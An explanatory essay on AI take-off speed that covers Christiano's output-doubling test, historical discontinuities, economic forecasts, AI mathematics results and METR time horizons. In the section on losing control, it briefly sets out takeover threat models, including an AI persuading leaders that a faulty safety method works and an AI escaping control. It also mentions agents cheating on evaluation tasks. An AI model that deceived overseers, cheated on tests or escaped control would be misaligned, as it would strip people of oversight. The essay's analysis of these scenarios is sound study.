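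Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". These terms describe the shape of progress better, but they don't indicate how long it takes. Davidson's middle forecast was a smooth take-off of about three years, which is slow compared with Bostrom's minutes to days and extremely fast compared with the Industrial Revolution.

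## Take-off defined by the growth of world output

Paul Christiano's definition of take-off uses only economic statistics, so applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as human-level AI. In 2018 he proposed calling take-off slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If output doubles in a single year without having first doubled in four, take-off is fast. He expected the same order on other timescales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

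World output must grow by an average of about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one year. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). At that rate, output would take about 23 years to double.

Two invented economies show how the test works. Both start at 100, grow by 3% in the first year and double in the sixth.

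| Year | Economy A: growth | Economy A: output | Economy B: growth | Economy B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 25% | 153 | 11% | 122 |
| 5 | 50% | 229 | 33% | 163 |
| 6 | 100% | 459 | 100% | 326 |

In economy A, output rises 2.2-fold from year 2 through year 5, so the four-year doubling is complete before year 6 and take-off is slow. In economy B, output rises only 1.6-fold over the same four years, so take-off is fast. The growth rate doubles every year in A and roughly triples each year in the last three years of B. The borderline between slow and fast take-off is a growth rate that rises about 2.2-fold each year.

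"Slow" therefore includes some very rapid change, since economy A takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a year. Even hyperbolic growth usually counts as slow, because the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes more than four years only if the exponent r is above 3. Kremer's and Roodman's estimates of r for human history are well below that. Christiano's test would classify growth with r = 2 as slow, even though output would double in four years, then two, then one, and would become infinite eight years after the four-year doubling began.

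### Why Christiano chose output

Christiano expects people to build very powerful AI some time before they build incredibly powerful AI. For example, the earlier systems might raise growth to 50% a year but not to 100%. He thinks the gap would probably last years rather than months or decades. He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would have nearly as much impact. He thinks history mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

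He answers several arguments for a sudden jump in the same way. If an advanced AI could improve itself, a less advanced one would already have been improving itself more slowly. If training a much larger model produced a leap in ability, somebody would probably have trained a smaller one first.

He was interested in output as a rough indicator of other effects, including military advantages. If take-off is slow, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI arrives, and most people will probably be alarmed. If it is fast, the most powerful AI could arrive in a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

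The test has no answer if output never doubles that quickly, so take-off may also be neither slow nor fast. AI might, for example, raise growth to 6% a year and no further. The test also has no answer for the sudden take-off that Yudkowsky mainly expects, in which growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. Scott Alexander remarks in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that output would probably still work as a measure in that case if someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AIs built afterwards.

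### Farming was fast and industry slow, perhaps

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the test to history. For each doubling of world output, it checks whether output had already doubled within a period at most four times as long. It finds only two cases where output had not, both between 10,000 and 3000 BC.

Most of the study's figures come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), whose table shows how close each case was. The third column below uses rough interpolation where De Long gives no figure for a date.

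| Doubling | Years it took | Growth over the preceding period four times as long | Had output doubled that slowly, or faster, before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 | 1.2-fold | Probably not |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 | 1.8-fold | No |
| AD 1300–1600 | 300 | 1.8-fold | Yes, for example from 1000 to 500 BC |
| AD 1800–1850 | 50 | 2.3-fold | Yes, from 1600 to 1800 |

By this test, farming was a fast take-off and industry a slow one. The growth after 1300 is almost another exception, but output had fallen over the previous two centuries, so part of that growth was recovery.

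The result for the Industrial Revolution is fairly secure, because output more than doubled between 1600 and 1800 in all three versions of De Long's series, which treat early incomes and new products differently. The revolution may have been a break with the past, as Garfinkel argues, but it happened slowly enough to pass the test.

The result for farming is much weaker. If output in 8000 BC was about 10% lower than De Long's estimate, it doubled over the next 4,000 years and the second exception disappears. The first exception would disappear if output around 34,000 BC was about 40% lower than his figures imply. Historians' uncertainty about population in this period is around 100%, so errors of either size are quite possible. De Long also notes that one author put the population of 5000 BC about eight times higher than everyone else did. That would move most of the growth to before 5000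 BC, making the first exception larger and probably removing the second. The dates in the series are also thousands of years apart, so a population could have doubled and collapsed between two of them without appearing in the data.

Even if farming was a fast take-off, nobody alive at the time could have noticed it, because output that doubles in 1,000 years grows by about 0.07% a year. The test compares how long each doubling takes with how long earlier ones took, so it can classify a change as fast however many years it takes.

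The Industrial Revolution is closer to what Christiano means by slow take-off, which he has described as resembling it but 10 to 100 times faster. World output doubled in under 200 years and then in 50. At fifty times the speed, it would have doubled in under four years and then in one.

### Losing control before output rises

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts study, has argued that output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but not necessarily at the same time, and he thinks control could easily be lost first.

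To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established businesses. A takeover might need much less time. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might only have to persuade those in power that a faulty safety method worked, which would be easier if many respected people already believed it. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but could still be worth it to a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret and off the market.

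Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not grow rapidly until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already exceptional by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought. The example still shows that a change can be obvious in the countries where it begins before it is visible in world totals.

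Christiano's answer was that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could use each generation to speed up the economy before a much better one arrived. This did not change Kokotajlo's mind much. He describes two futures in which the test would give a misleading answer:

- Useful AI takes several years to spread through the economy. People see it coming, and there are plenty of accidents and warnings, but by the time it affects output, far better systems exist. Growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, so the test says "fast".
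- A government combines the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gets beyond anyone's control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the test says "slow".

These scenarios are enough to show that nobody should rely on a four-year doubling of output as a warning. They don't show that control will be lost before growth rises, and Kokotajlo does not claim that they do. He prefers to define take-off speed by whether there are early warnings, whether people understand the risk, and whether power is divided among many AI systems and groups. Those questions matter more than output, but he admits that the definition is imprecise, and two people who disagreed about the speed of take-off would find it hard to settle a bet with it.

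### When AI is too small to show up

AI could also improve steadily and still fail the test. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI produces and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows quickly, it has little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI and people do the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. In this model, whether take-off is slow depends on how fast AI's output grows. In the table, everything else is assumed to stay constant.

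| AI output each year is multiplied by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, compared with everything else | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 times as large | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3 | equal | 2.0-fold | Borderline |
| 4 | half as large | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10 | an eighth as large | 1.1-fold | Fast |

With ordinary growth in the rest of the economy, the borderline case just passes. Christiano thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year, which by itself would make take-off fast. But he expected several things to slow it. People and AI can produce more together than separately, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this would make take-off clearly slow if AI remained worse at long tasks. Companies also need time to build more computers, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace forever.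 However, if half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could accelerate while AI's share of the economy was still tiny.

Christiano originally gave a 30% chance of a fast take-off by his own test. He later raised this to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on cases close to the borderline. This makes the test less useful, because two nearly identical futures can fall on opposite sides of the line. Christiano could also lose the bet on output even if his underlying claim, that weaker AI will have large effects first, is roughly right.

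### What the statistics count

Output is hard to compare over time when technology changes what people buy. Suppose a typical set of purchases costs $100, half of it for things AI can make and half for things it can barely affect. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the set costs $55, so the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the set still costs just over $50, and the same income buys about twice as much. The second AI is far more productive, but measured output is only about 10% higher. Statisticians update the set as spending changes, but spending tends to shift towards whatever has not become cheap.

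New products create a similar problem in De Long's figures. By his estimate, about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary. With this adjustment, world output doubled between 1800 and 1850 instead of rising by 45%. If AI produces many things that have no earlier equivalent, a similar choice by statisticians could determine whether measured output doubles in one year or several.

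Regulation and slow adoption can delay growth even when output is measured well. Factories had to reorganise, for example, before electric motors brought much benefit. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that such technologies can even reduce output at first, because companies must pay for the changes. A delay of a few years, which would not have mattered much in the Industrial Revolution, matters a great deal in a test that depends on whether one doubling of output finishes before another begins, particularly if AI improves greatly in the meantime.

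### The economy in 2026

AI has so far had little effect on total output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would have developed without the recent boom in data-centre construction. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. The effect was about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices was included.

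These estimates cover extra spending, not work done by AI. Furman left out productivity gains, which he calls "debatable and not large". He also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and may understate them. The deduction for imports matters less for world output, because a chip that the United States buys from Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP. But even the full 1.3%, built up over about two years, is far less than growth of 19% a year.

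In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly predates the spread of generative AI. Most companies still use AI only lightly or not at all, but the economists think large and lasting gains are likely.

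The International Monetary Fund does not expect a sudden change in the growth of world output soon. The China Securities Journal reports in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that in the Fund's scenario where AI investment pays off unusually well, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast.

By Christiano's test, then, take-off has not begun. But AI has started solving famous problems in mathematics, so its abilities have advanced well ahead of its effect on output, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. This lag makes it difficult for take-off to be both slow and very early. If the first one-year doubling of output began in January 2031, a slow take-off would require the four-year doubling to begin by January 2027. If output grew by 3.4% in 2027, as the Fund expects, it would then have to grow by an average of about 25% a year for three years. If the first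 one-year doubling were still fifteen years away, there would be plenty of time for a four-year doubling first.

### Who expects the test to be passed

People who expect powerful AI soon tend to expect a fast take-off by this measure. In an online discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of one at about 85%. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would give a slow take-off far less than a 30% chance, because so many things have to go right. AI has to become good enough to double the economy, companies have to use it widely, regulators have to let them, and all of this has to happen at least four years before superintelligence arrives.

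Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more evenly divided. In April 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was a 57% chance of a slow take-off, based on 221 people's forecasts. But the forecast on a related question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), was only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. A one-year doubling would normally produce a four-year doubling too, so the 43% should include both slow and fast take-offs. The two forecasts are consistent only if people answering the first question assumed a take-off would happen, or allowed for one after 2050. Both forecasts are also more than a year old, so they may be out of date.

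Economists mostly expect neither kind of take-off. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public about US growth, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 3.5%. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and at that rate output would still take about 13 years to double. The experts disagreed mainly about how much highly capable AI would change the economy, so people who agree about the technology may still make very different predictions about Christiano's test.

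## What makes a change sudden

A doubling time measures speed, but people who call a change sudden often mean something else, such as a jump above the earlier trend, a rise in the growth rate, or a change that nobody predicted. These don't always happen together. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-powered cars arrived and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record was even ten years ahead of the long-run trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but nobody built a larger one for some forty years. An engineer who followed rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the huge jump in the speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all three cases, along with dozens of other trends that the research group AI Impacts examined.

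### Jumps measured in years

Grace and her colleagues call a leap above trend a discontinuity, and measure it by how many years early the progress came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new version now scores 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the progress came 95 years early.

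The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years and large if it was at least 100. They called it robust if they judged that the new point clearly departed from the earlier trend. Such a departure is hard to establish when the trend is short or noisy.

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some suggestions were its own, and others came from people who responded to a request that offered a bounty. It then looked for measurements with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, and twelve contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

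| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
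| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
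| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Several famous inventions did not cause clear jumps. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. Neither of the two AI trends jumped. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, and the best chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that being four years ahead in 2008 stands out.

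Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but the researchers went looking for jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably much lower. Nuño Sempere checked 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and thought there had been big jumps in 12 of them. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8%, and Sempere suspected that even 8% was too high.

Jumps were also more common in features that people were not mainly trying to improve. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. People don't buy ships for size alone, and the *Great Eastern*, a very large ship, ran at a loss for years. This gives some support to Christiano's view that technologies improve smoothly in whatever people are paying for, although Grace left open whether direct effort makes jumps less likely. Nuclear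 weapons are a difficult case for this view because governments wanted them very badly, even though they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes had gradually been getting faster for sixteen years before one could make the crossing. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, a speed that ocean liners reached in about 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

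Missiles had even less chance of a gradual entry. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so the speed record was bound to jump whenever they first had enough range. Someone could have foreseen the jump by watching rockets, but not by watching the record alone. *Description vs simulated prediction*, another product of the AI Impacts project, separates how progress happened from whether anyone could have forecast it at the time.

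AI could produce a jump in the same way. For years, a system might write code far faster than people without being reliable enough to run a project alone. Once it became reliable enough, projects would suddenly move at its speed instead of at human speed.

Jumps often come with a change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that someone should check. The pyramids are a reason not to rely on this inference. Egyptian builders broke the height record five times in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

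Hanson's transitions to farming and industry are jumps in the growth rate of world output. Neither required output to leap above its trend in any particular year.

### Continuous but steep

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Matthew Barnett calls take-off continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from past progress. This rules out a large jump above trend, but the trend itself can be steep. An ability that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold in three years while staying on trend. Raemon gives this as a reason to say "smooth" rather than "slow" take-off.

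Measuring jumps in calendar years makes the problem worse. If an ability doubles every four months, a new system that is eight times better than expected is only one year ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts would not count as a discontinuity. A ten-year jump would require a system about a billion times better than expected. A ten-year threshold works well for slow-moving trends such as cathedral building, but for fast-moving AI trends, counting how many doublings came at once would be better.

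Hyperbolic trends cause a different difficulty, because they reach infinity at a finite date and a change can't be further ahead of the trend than the time left before that date. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. If warships were growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead. But their size followed a hyperbola that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. Against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead, which was about as far ahead as it could be.

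The same limit applies to Roodman's model of world output, in which output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Against that curve, a rise in output in 2027 could be at most 20 years ahead of trend, however large it was. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* makes the general point that whether something counts as a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate. So people who disagree about the shape of history will also disagree about which future events are jumps.

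### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A recent result in mathematics shows how much the choice of baseline matters even when the figures are exact. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that divides each matrix into four blocks and needs only seven multiplications of blocks instead of the usual eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can reach.

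In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the best known value for the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.3755. Researchers refined their approach for the next 34 years, reaching 2.3713 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics included a value below 2.258 in late September 2026 and reached 2.25 on 2 October. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4, and formalized that value in the proof checker Lean.

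The fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 is 0.1213. Three baselines turn this into three very different numbers of years.

| Baseline | Average fall per year | Years needed for a fall of 0.1213 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 6 |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | about 990 |

Measured from the 2024 record, the advance took about two years, so it was roughly 4, 13 or 990 years ahead of trend. Under AI Impacts' definitions, these figures correspond to no discontinuity, a moderate one and a large one, respectively. Rounding the 1990 value from 2.3755 to 2.376, as many people do, lowers the last figure from about 990 years to about 885.

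The period from 1969 to 1990 is a better guide to what a new idea might add than the recent pace, because it included several new approaches. The recent pace, which a forecaster in 2024 would naturally have used, shows what people could gain by refining one approach, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had already reported that this approach was near its limit. By the standard of 1969 to 1990, the 2026 result was an ordinary advance after a long period without one, although this time an AI found the new idea.

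Mathematical methods also tend to deliver their gains all at once. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version of the new algorithm that depends on an adjustable whole number c. Its basic step recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications. For a given c, the method can get as close as anyone likes to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

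With c = 10 this is 2.367, which would have beaten the 2024 record by less than 0.005. With c = 20 it is 2.307, with c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25. A mathematician can let c grow without limit in the first paper, whereas in engineering each of those values might have taken a new model and another year of work.

OpenAI's matrix multiplication algorithm did not produce a jump in speed on real computers. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that the constant factors hidden in the formula are so large that the method would save time only for impossibly big matrices. The result was surprising both because the exponent fell much further than recent progress had suggested and because it stopped at 2.25, when many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. People understood the new method quickly, and Shpilka (2026) presented it to other computer scientists within a month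 in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

### A burst of solved problems

A single result could be a fluke, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open mathematics problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mainly refuting claims that needed only a single counterexample.

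An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, provides another baseline. It collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half of such problems are resolved within about 100 years. At that rate, about a third of 1% of open problems would be resolved in six months, and resolving 32 out of a hundred would take about 56 years. By djbinder's figures, resolving 32 problems would take at least 34 years at the average pace since 1992, or eight years at the pace of the best earlier year.

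The best earlier year is a poor baseline because it was exceptional by definition. The Wikipedia sample is also biased, since people remember some conjectures only because someone eventually proved them. Still, both of the more reasonable baselines give a jump of several decades, which AI Impacts would call moderate. The jump was also extremely fast, and the rate of progress clearly rose. That rate cannot last long on this list, because at 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would be solved in little more than a year.

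### The same progress on different scales

Steady progress can look sudden or gradual depending on the units. Ord uses chess as an example. Each 400 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program starts 400 points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year while the champion's rating stays fixed, its odds of beating the champion rise from 1 to 10 to even in eight years.

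| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Odds of winning a game | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning an 11-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.3 | 24% | 3% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% | 97% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The table ignores draws. The rating rises in a straight line and the odds rise exponentially. The chance of winning a match hardly moves for four years, then rises from 3% to 97% over the next eight. Someone who followed only the match results would think computers had suddenly learned to play chess.

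Researchers had a similar argument about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked, larger models had, and extrapolation from the smaller models could not have predicted. On some arithmetic tasks, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 70% of the time, it will get the whole answer right only about 3% of the time. At 90% accuracy per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities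 they examined on one large set of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match.

Later work partly restored the case for thresholds. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. This sometimes let them predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, so an ability that appears abruptly can still be partly predictable.

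All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, because some work, such as a mathematical proof, fails if any step is wrong. If a proof takes 200 steps and an AI gets each right 98% of the time, it completes the whole proof correctly about 2% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 82% of the time. Real systems can check their work and try again, so this example is oversimplified, but it suggests how a fairly smooth gain in reliability could have contributed to the sudden burst of solved problems in mathematics.

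### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 debate was largely about which trends to trust. Christiano, who expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, thought that anyone predicting a sharp break should be able to name a trend that would break. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to find a smooth curve after the event. Language models had steadily become better at predicting the next word, but no one had been able to tell from that curve which useful abilities would appear, or when.

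Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected most trends to hold for some time and the important break to come late. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students have nine hours to solve six problems. In early 2022 Christiano wrote down the terms. He put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal under contest conditions by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

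Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold in 2024, but they took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored at gold-medal level within the time limit, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions at only 4%, and that forecast held up, since both models failed on the sixth problem.

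The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general outlook. He had given the gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Without a gold medal, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1, because both had expected that outcome, Christiano at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%.

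The olympiad gold medal is also stronger evidence that people were surprised than that progress jumped. An AI that misses gold by a single point and wins it the next year is not obviously breaking a trend, and much of the difference was in how long the AI took to solve the problems. No company pulled far ahead of the others, either. The mathematician Daniel Litt soon said, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that basically every frontier model had achieved olympiad gold. That is closer to Christiano's picture of many developers improving together than to a single project leaping ahead, even though the medal came sooner than he expected.

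## How the speed of AI progress is measured in 2026

The olympiad bet settled whether AI would reach one milestone by one date. Researchers have to repeat the same measurement for years to tell whether progress is speeding up, which is hard because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on most tests. Some current measures track what AI can do, while others track the share of AI research done by AI or revenue from AI sales.

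### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
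2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, giving the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of five hours.

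The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. It also doesn't show how unevenly agents perform on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals start each task without any background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, while someone who knew the project might need much less time.

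*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time seems to be shrinking, as it would in superexponential growth. There is fairly good evidence that progress has been faster since 2023 than before, but much weaker evidence that it is still accelerating. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at about 6.5 months for the period since 2019 and 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023. The latest figure is about 110 days, but the January estimate's margin of error already extended down to 107. The drop from 131 days to 110 is also smaller than the one caused by a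 change of method in the January update, where a larger set of tasks shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### How far to trust the horizon

Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and that the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The November figure of 27 hours does not refute this, because it comes from harder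 tasks. Tests with longer tasks are expensive to make, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when failed human attempts were counted, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled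 people, which the public data cannot rule out.

The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the time horizon also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved steadily would seem to improve suddenly as its horizon passed through the easier range.

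Cotra wonders whether task length stops being a meaningful measure of AI ability for very long tasks. Unlike debugging one fault, a year-long software project is usually a collection of shorter jobs that several people can share. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

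Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon could become infinite without the AI having general intelligence. He compares the time horizon to the average time between failures. A system with a 1% chance of failing each hour lasts about 100 hours on average, and one with a 0.1% chance lasts about 1,000. If the chance falls to zero, the average becomes infinite, although the hourly success rate has risen only from 99.9% to 100%. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas. Another system might do much harder tasks with less computing power.

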